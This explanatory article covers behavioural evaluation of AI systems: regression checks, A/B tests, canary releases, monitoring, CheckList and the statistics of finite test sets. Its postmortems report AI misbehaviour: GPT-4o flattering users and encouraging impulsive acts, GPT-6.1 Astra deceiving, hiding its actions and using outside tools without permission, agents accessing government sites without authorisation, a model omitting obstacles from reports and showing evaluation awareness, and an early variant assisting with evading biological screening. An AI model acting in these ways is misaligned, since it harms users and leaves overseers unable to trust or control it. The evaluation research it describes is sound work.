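# Strengths and weaknesses of behavioural evaluation in regression checks, A/B tests and deployment monitoring

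## What behavioural evaluation is and where developers use it

Behavioural evaluation is the practice of judging an AI system by its outputs on given inputs, without examining its internal workings. In the simplest case, a tester types a question, reads the answer and decides whether it is acceptable. White-box methods instead use the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity or its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about research at the AI company Anthropic, counts a model's written reasoning as behaviour, along with its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the same reasoning in a middle category, "gray-box" access. Lindsey's usage is more convenient because anyone who can see the reasoning can read it without examining the model's internals.

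Developers use behavioural evaluation both before and after release. Before release, they run a regression check, which compares a new version with the old one to find what has got worse. With live users, they can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to one of two versions and compares what the two groups do. Deployment monitoring measures a system's behaviour while real users interact with it.

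### One update, from test set to full release

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot whose users complain that its answers are out of date. Its engineers train a new version that searches the web more readily. They begin with offline evaluation, which means running the model on a stored set of inputs and scoring the outputs, with no user involved.

Scoring needs a grader, which is a person, a rule or a second model that labels an output as good, bad or an instance of some behaviour. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes the trade-offs. A rule written in code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects correct answers in forms its author did not foresee. A model can grade free text against written criteria, but its grades vary from run to run and somebody has to calibrate them against human judgement. Human experts set the standard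 for both, but they are slow and expensive. For the chatbot, a rule can check whether the model used the search tool, and a second model can check whether the answer follows from the pages the search returned.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the grader. If every stored question needs a search, a chatbot that searches for everything gets a perfect score. Anthropic encountered this problem with web search in Claude, and wrote some questions that the model should look up, such as the weather, and others that it should already know the answer to, such as who founded Apple. Engineers also run each question several times, because outputs vary. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time.

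A regression check compares the new version's results with the old version's on the same questions. Comparing only the totals is not enough, because a higher total can hide new errors. If the old version got 900 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 920, the new version may have gained 50 questions and lost 30. Each of those 30 is a negative flip, a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The engineers then decide whether to go on, fix something or stop. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes making that decision a formal gate in fields such as clinical research, with a frozen set of tests that runs again whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Some developers also run a deployment simulation, in which they replay real past conversations and have the unreleased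 model write the next reply.

Next, people who know the product well talk to the new version without a script and judge it by their own sense of how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls these sessions "vibe checks" and lists them among the company's release checks. One of the imagined company's testers notices that the chatbot now opens every reply by announcing that it has searched the web. No stored question covered that habit. The team can hold the release, or let it through and write a new test. OpenAI now has a longer stage of this kind for its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places internal deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour, before external deployment.

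The next step is a canary release, which gives the change to a small share of traffic first so that faults show before everyone has it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance on running large services, gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, making the overall error rate 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. The small share limits the harm to users but also makes the fault nearly invisible in the total, so engineers have to chart the canary separately. Most of the checking is automated. Software compares error rates and response times between the canary and the rest of the traffic, and if they differ too much, it pauses or reverses the rollout, or alerts an engineer. A canary can reveal faults that a quiet test environment would never produce, such as the chatbot's search tool timing out under real load.

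Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, and the two use much the same machinery. The article *Canary Release* (2014) still advises teams to keep them separate, because a canary is meant to catch breakage and should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test checks a hypothesis and may need days to gather enough data. In the chatbot's A/B test, the company compares how often users in each group click thumbs-up and how many return the next day. These are proxy metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for what matters, in this case whether the answers were correct and useful. If the new version does better on these metrics, the company launches it.

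*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives three purposes for monitoring a system after launch: confirming that it works as expected in real conditions, tracking unforeseen outputs and drift, and spotting unexpected consequences in new settings. The chatbot company might have a second model read a sample of conversations and flag answers that cite a page which does not support them. A behaviour's prevalence is the share of real conversations in which it occurs. If the prevalence of false citations rises, engineers can change the chatbot's instructions or restore the old version, and they can add the conversations that went wrong to the offline set. Rao and colleagues give another reason to monitor, which is that some models can detect an evaluation and may therefore behave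 differently in use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested.

### Why developers judge by outputs

Behavioural evaluation is close to the only method available to many testers, because they cannot inspect the model itself. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that companies have grown more restrictive about their data and model designs as competition has increased, which leaves outside researchers to query the deployed system. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties often get no more than an API, an interface through which their software sends inputs and receives outputs. A firm that builds its product on another company's model has only somewhat more access, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes as grey-box. The firm holds the prompts,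 the logs and the record of tool calls, but not the weights or the training data.

Developers can also run the same stored set of behavioural test questions on last year's model, this year's model and a competitor's, whatever their designs, while a detector fitted to one model's internal activity generally needs refitting for the next. Anthropic reports that teams with a test set can move to a new model in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models and benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but it is plausible that having a test set ready shortens the work.

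Once the graders exist, repeating an evaluation takes little effort. A team can start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, in Anthropic's estimate, and later run thousands of tasks on every code change. But a bad grader will repeat its mistakes on every run. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive software wrapper around the model, the score rose to 95%.

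For product teams, the strongest argument for behavioural evaluation is that it can test something close to what users meet. A chatbot user deals with a model, hidden instructions, a search tool, filters and the servers that run it all. Zhou points out that small changes to a prompt template or to document retrieval can alter outputs significantly, with no visible change in the host application's code. If the search tool starts returning last month's pages, inspecting the weights would reveal nothing, because they have not changed. A test question about this week's news would expose the fault at once, but only if the test runs through the same search tool that users get. An offline run on the bare model would also miss the fault, which is why Anthropic insists that the system under test should work roughly as the one in production does.

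### From black-box testing to CheckList

Software engineers worked this way long before anyone applied it to language models. In black-box testing, the subject of a 1995 book by Boris Beizer, the tester checks a program's outputs against its inputs without needing to know its internal structure. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea to language processing with CheckList, a method and software tool. Researchers at the time mostly judged a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which they had kept back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that held-out data often contains the same biases as the training data, so it overstates the model's performance, and that a single figure gives little clue to where the model fails.

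CheckList organises tests in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known right answers, much like a unit test in software. An invariance test changes something irrelevant in an input and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The last two types need no labelled data, because they check only how two outputs relate. Testers can generate hundreds of sentences by filling in a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" from word lists.

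Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests in November 2019 on commercial sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These services label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the share of cases that each service failed.

| Test type | Example and expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." is positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
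| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." is positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Invariance | Swapping one place name for another in a tweet changes nothing | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame." to a tweet does not make it more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These were mature products under regular testing, with paying customers to report faults. The contrast between accuracy and test results is sharpest for two research models given the same tests, BERT and RoBERTa. They classified 92.7% and 94.8% of a standard set of movie reviews correctly, and did almost as well on the reviews that contained a negation. But BERT failed 84.8% of the sentences built like the one about the plane. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of those, but 30.2% of sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was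 great."

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service, which found many bugs it had not known about even though it already had its own benchmarks for negation. In a separate study, 18 practitioners each had two hours to test BERT on spotting duplicate questions. Those with no guidance found an average of 2.2 notable bugs each, while those with the list of abilities and the templates found 6.2. The figures are rough because each group had only six people, but the gap is wide.

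A grid like this can also compare versions. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) uses similar tests in a regression check that can automatically block a release. In one trial, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 0.46 to 0.73. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share that kept the right label after the tool inserted stray spaces fell from 0.69 to 0.45. The old version was weak enough that few users would have missed it. Still, an engineer looking only at accuracy would have released the new version without knowing that stray spaces now changed its correct labels more often.

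Failing such a test proves more than passing it. All three commercial services correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail a simple check. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that results therefore depend on the techniques an evaluator uses. A system can fail every time it receives a certain kind of request without that failure ever appearing in the test set. A passing result then falsely reassures the developer that the system lacks the fault the test was meant to find.

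Even when a test fails, the result rarely shows why. The 100% in the table could come from a gap in the training data, a limit of the model or a bug in the surrounding product, and each would need a different fix. Lindsey reports that investigations of recent misbehaviour by AI systems often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and says this is one reason Anthropic invests in white-box tools.

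Test data can also contain dataset artifacts, which are patterns that let a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. BERT and RoBERTa beat human accuracy on the benchmark for duplicate questions, but BERT failed 65.8% and RoBERTa 98.6% of simple pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?". Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the models relied on shortcuts such as matching names. Writing new test inputs may not solve this problem. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that inputs built by rule of thumb can themselves be biased and give misleading results. A developer who promotes the higher-scoring version may therefore be choosing the one that best exploits flaws in the test data.

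## Three updates that passed their tests and failed in use

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in offline evaluation and in an A/B test, then began withdrawing it four days later. Anthropic has described two similar episodes, one in 2025 and one in 2026, in which users complained that its model Claude had got worse but the company's tests at first showed little or nothing wrong. In postmortems of all three episodes, the developers explained what happened, what they would change, and which checks each faulty change had passed.

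### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

ChatGPT began offering GPT-4o in May 2024, and OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for release.

Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the model's behaviour depends on the weight each signal gets. In the April update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened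 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

In the release checks, the combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, for example about suicide. None of the release checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process.

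The testers who talked to the model without a script came closest to finding the fault. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over a few experts' unease, which it later described as "the wrong call". It does not say how often testers have the same feeling about an update that turns out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give such a comment next time.

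Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This mattered more than OpenAI had expected, because many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A short A/B test measures how much an answer pleases users at the time, which helps explain why the test users approved of the update. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

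The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Deployment monitoring had found in about three days a fault that the release checks had let through. The fault was easy to detect because the update had reached everyone and the problem showed in ordinary conversation. But monitoring found it only after the public had been exposed to it, when, by OpenAI's figure, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

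Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch. OpenAI had said little about this update because it expected few people to notice, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

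OpenAI's account of the cause is less certain than its account of the missed test. It calls the former an early assessment and says the changes "may have played a part". OpenAI could check this by retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal and measuring sycophancy again, but it reports no such experiment.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic changed the software that runs Claude, and three separate faults followed. None involved retraining the model. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how it failed to meet that aim.

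The routing error came first, on 5 August. Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

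About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message answered by the wrong type of server. A fault that at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred can reach that many people because each person sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 of them would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30% chance of meeting the fault at least once. The chances were not actually independent, because routing was "sticky", so after the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The fault was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. Anthropic puts the peak at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

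The second fault was easier to see. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle of it, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The history of the remaining fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token as Claude was choosing the next one. They added a workaround. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random among the likely ones. The model is too large for one chip, so the servers have to rank probabilities held on many chips. The engineers later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as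 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens highest.

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic released a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have reached Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though it could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. The bug appeared and disappeared with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, so one correct answer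 to a stored test question was weak evidence that the bug was absent.

Anthropic's usual checks on such changes include benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a canary release, but they did not catch these faults. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a server inserts a wrong token into a program and Claude then repairs the error, a benchmark that scores only the finished program still records a success, even though the user saw the mistake and waited for the repair. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough between runs to hide a small loss. In addition, a fault that affects only 0.8% of requests has little effect on an average score.

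Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the ordinary variation in feedback. It began investigating late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones users have not reported, and this slowed the work because the engineers needed those conversations to reproduce the bugs. The symptoms also differed between platforms and models, which made the complaints look random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load balancing change, which had seemed routine.

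That last detail shows a weakness in how developers use regression checks. Engineers run one when they think a change could affect the answers, and few would have run one for load balancing. In response, Anthropic promised to evaluate quality continuously on its production systems. It also wrote evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, added a test for unexpected characters, and planned tools for investigating user feedback while protecting users' privacy. It replaced the shortcut for ranking tokens with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

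### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next complaints concerned Claude Code, where the model edits files and runs commands over long sessions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. This time the company could immediately confirm that the API and the software serving the model were working properly. The evaluations it wrote after the 2025 faults may have helped, though Anthropic does not say so.

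One of the changes was a deliberate trade-off. Claude Code has a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium and explained why in a message inside the product. Its tests had already shown that at medium effort the model did slightly worse but answered much sooner on most tasks, and the company decided this was worthwhile.

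Many users disagreed, and soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default. On 7 April it reversed the change, after users said they would rather have the more intelligent model by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Anthropic does not give enough detail to tell whether its tests understated the loss or users cared more about it. In either case, the offline evaluations correctly showed a loss before release, but they could not show how users would weigh a slightly worse answer against a shorter wait.

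The other two changes reduced quality in ways that the tests had missed. On 26 March Anthropic released a change intended to save money for people who returned to an idle session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or used a tool. The servers also store recent conversations temporarily in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but they discard this copy after a period of inactivity. Someone who came back after an hour would therefore have to pay for processing the whole history again. To reduce the amount of processing, engineers decided to clear the old reasoning once when the person returned.

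Because of a bug, the software cleared Claude's older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had done things. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and saw it make odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic thinks this happened because each deletion changed the history, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to process more text.

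The faulty code had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a quick test would never reach. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even engineers who tried the public version could therefore miss it, and they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

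Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes again. With access to the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Code review is not behavioural evaluation, and here it could have exposed a fault without an hour's wait for it to appear. But this result is only modest evidence for code review, because reviewers had approved the code before release and Anthropic ran the new review on changes it already knew were faulty.

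The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, and Anthropic wanted shorter answers, so it instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no regression in the evaluations it ran during several weeks of internal testing, and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

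During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure what each one did, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks were in the one that showed the drop. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop of that size by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation here because both models scored lower. Withdrawing one line of a prompt also takes little effort, so the company did not need strong evidence to act.

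As in 2025, the changes reached different groups of users at different times, so the result looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. It credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code, and it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promises longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

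### How the seven changes compare

The table treats each change separately. The days run from the start of release to the first fix or the start of the rollback.

| Change | What users met | Days | What the developer added or promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery, encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | 4 | Sycophancy evaluations; testers' doubts can block a launch |
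| Routing error, August 2025 | Worse answers, often several in a row | 30 | Continuous evaluation on production systems |
| Corrupted output, August 2025 | Stray foreign characters, syntax errors | 8 | A test for unexpected characters |
| Token-ranking bug, August 2025 | Worse answers that came and went | 9 for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | Exact ranking; more sensitive evaluations |
| Lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | A less intelligent but faster tool | 34 | Longer trials and gradual rollouts |
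| Deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits reached sooner | 15 | More staff on the public version; better code review |
| Length limit, April 2026 | Worse coding | 4 | Broad evaluations for every change to the prompt |

The delays depended on more than how well monitoring worked. The GPT-4o update affected everyone at once and was reversed within days, while the routing error started in a small share of requests and lasted a month. But the length limit was reversed just as quickly as the GPT-4o update, probably because an investigation was already under way. The lower reasoning effort lasted longest, even though users complained soon after its release, because Anthropic tried other remedies before reversing it.

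Nearly every entry in the last column addresses the failure beside it. This is sensible, since a sycophancy test should catch the next sycophantic update, but it gives little protection against a fault that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's promises after the 2025 postmortem mostly concerned the servers that run the model, but the problems in 2026 came from a default setting, the handling of idle sessions and a line of instructions.

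### Why postmortems give no miss rate

A developer's postmortem can credibly establish that a particular fault got past particular checks, since a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own tests. But developers have a stake in other claims they make. For example, Anthropic states that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. That may well be true, but customers have only the company's word for it.

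The larger limitation is that developers write these reports after something has gone wrong and people have noticed, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate from them, meaning the share of faulty updates that the tests let through. Suppose two companies each publish two postmortems in a year. One prepared 20 faulty updates and its tests stopped 18, a miss rate of 10%. The other prepared two and its tests stopped neither, a miss rate of 100%. A reader who had only the postmortems could not tell which company had the lower miss rate.

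The reports also don't show how often an update that passes its tests turns out to be faulty. Comparing the one notorious GPT-4o update with the handful of major updates OpenAI made that year could understate the rate, because the others may have had faults that drew no complaints. People notice a Thai word in an English answer, but they are much less likely to notice that a model's advice about a tax form has become slightly less accurate, and they may even welcome a mild increase in flattery.

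The bias therefore works in both directions. The tests look worse than they are because the faults they catch before release seldom become public, but they also look better than they are because faults that nobody notices after release never become public. Three postmortems cannot show which effect is larger.

### A release that testing stopped

One problem caught before release did become public in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that it was meant for both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed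 this the same day. The quoted words in the title are from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more willing to exceed its instructions to complete a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it reportedly tried to hide what it had or had not done, and that it acted through other companies' tools and services without asking permission. These are behavioural findings, and some came from comparing the new model with older ones, much as a regression check does.

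The decision fits the promise that OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its evaluations of deception mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it was describing "a blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model had to go through even before internal use. The two faults also differ in that OpenAI was testing for deception in 2026 and found it, but had no release test for sycophancy in 2025.

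The tests may not have been the only reason for the decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a difficult month for the company. A week before the delay, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the announcement. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model with the same scores. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make that decision.

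People outside the company also can't easily check whether the test results were correct. Users' complaints about a faulty update show that it should not have passed, but when a developer holds a model back, there is no public use to show whether it would have caused the predicted trouble. GPT-6.1 Astra might have deceived many people, or it might have done so only rarely outside the test conditions. OpenAI had good reason not to release it to find out, but the case is weaker evidence that tests caught a real problem than the GPT-4o update is that tests missed one.

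OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the report, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, and so interprets similar scores as a decline in alignment. The report does not prove this, but a passing score is less reassuring when the model more often recognises that it is being tested.

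Outside testers also caught a fault in this model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers received access on 26 October and tried several configurations, including one without the model's usual separate filters. In that configuration, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although a comparable early version of GPT-6 Astra had not behaved this way. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Every variant had refused these requests when the full production safeguards were on, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the fault.

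## What a finite number of tests can establish

A developer can use probability theory to work out how often a model that passes every test could still fail in use. The answer depends partly on how many tests the developer ran, but often more on where the tests came from. This is a narrower question than how often faulty updates pass their tests, which postmortems don't show.

### The rule of three

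Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of real conversations, and a developer picks n conversations at random to use as tests. Each test has a 1 − p chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a clean result rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

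(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests with no failures.

A chatbot that passes 10,000 such tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.03%, which is 3,000 failures a day at 10 million conversations a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. To lower that bound to three failures a day, the developer would need 10 million tests without a failure, as many as the day's conversations. Whether 3,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on how serious they are, since a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a clumsy paragraph.

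The rule also gives the number of tests needed for a given bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 299 prompts with no harmful answer, which is a feasible number. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even a test set that matches real use perfectly can miss a failure that will happen many times in the first week of deployment.

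A regression check is harder, because it has to show whether the failure rate has changed. Suppose a developer thinks a new version is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. If it then gives no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7% by Kaur's formula. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%, so an update that doubled the rate of a rare fault could easily pass.

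Evaluators can also learn more from each prompt by choosing tests on which safe and unsafe models are likely to behave differently. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. If the attack fails once, that result provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark meant to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% rate. The numbers are illustrative, and an attack that worked equally well on both models would provide no evidence. But the same principle explains why CheckList's negation templates found so much with so few sentences. However, a failure rate on specially chosen inputs is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, and somebody has to suspect the fault before writing the test.

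### Tests that count for less than their number

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent. If an engineer writes one question about refunds and rewords it 24 times, the 25 versions will tend to pass or fail together. If they always do, they count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out.

For cases in between, statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tests in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests. Kaur's example of 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The chatbot's 10,000 tests would then be equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests. As a rough guide, the bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.1%, or about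 10,000 failures a day.

Real benchmarks can contain far less independent evidence than their size suggests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, using about 45 variants of a question for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was about 0.9, which gives a design effect of about 40. The benchmark therefore provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions, too few to separate the three leading models, which scored within a point of each other.

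When every test passes, the results do not vary, so the developer cannot use them to estimate the correlation. The estimate has to come from other data, such as the results of an older version that failed some of the same tests.

Failures can also cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. One problem asked how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue. About 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, came when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one case, it had to find 2/7 of 84 and answered 12 instead of 24.

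The rule of three still holds when failures cluster like this, provided the tests are a random sample, because it concerns only the overall failure rate. But that rate can be a poor guide to any one person's experience. Someone whose work keeps involving the bad value will see the model fail repeatedly, while most people never will.

Kim and colleagues also used the clustering to reduce the number of test runs needed. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about 10 million samples with uniform random sampling. Their method first samples at random, then draws more heavily from inputs like those that failed, and corrects the estimate for this imbalance. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for equally precise results. It also revealed differences between models that look alike on ordinary accuracy. On one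 problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate failed 0.025% and 0.061% of the time. But the method needs some failures to learn from, so it is better for measuring a known weakness than for finding an unknown one. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

### How much another benchmark adds

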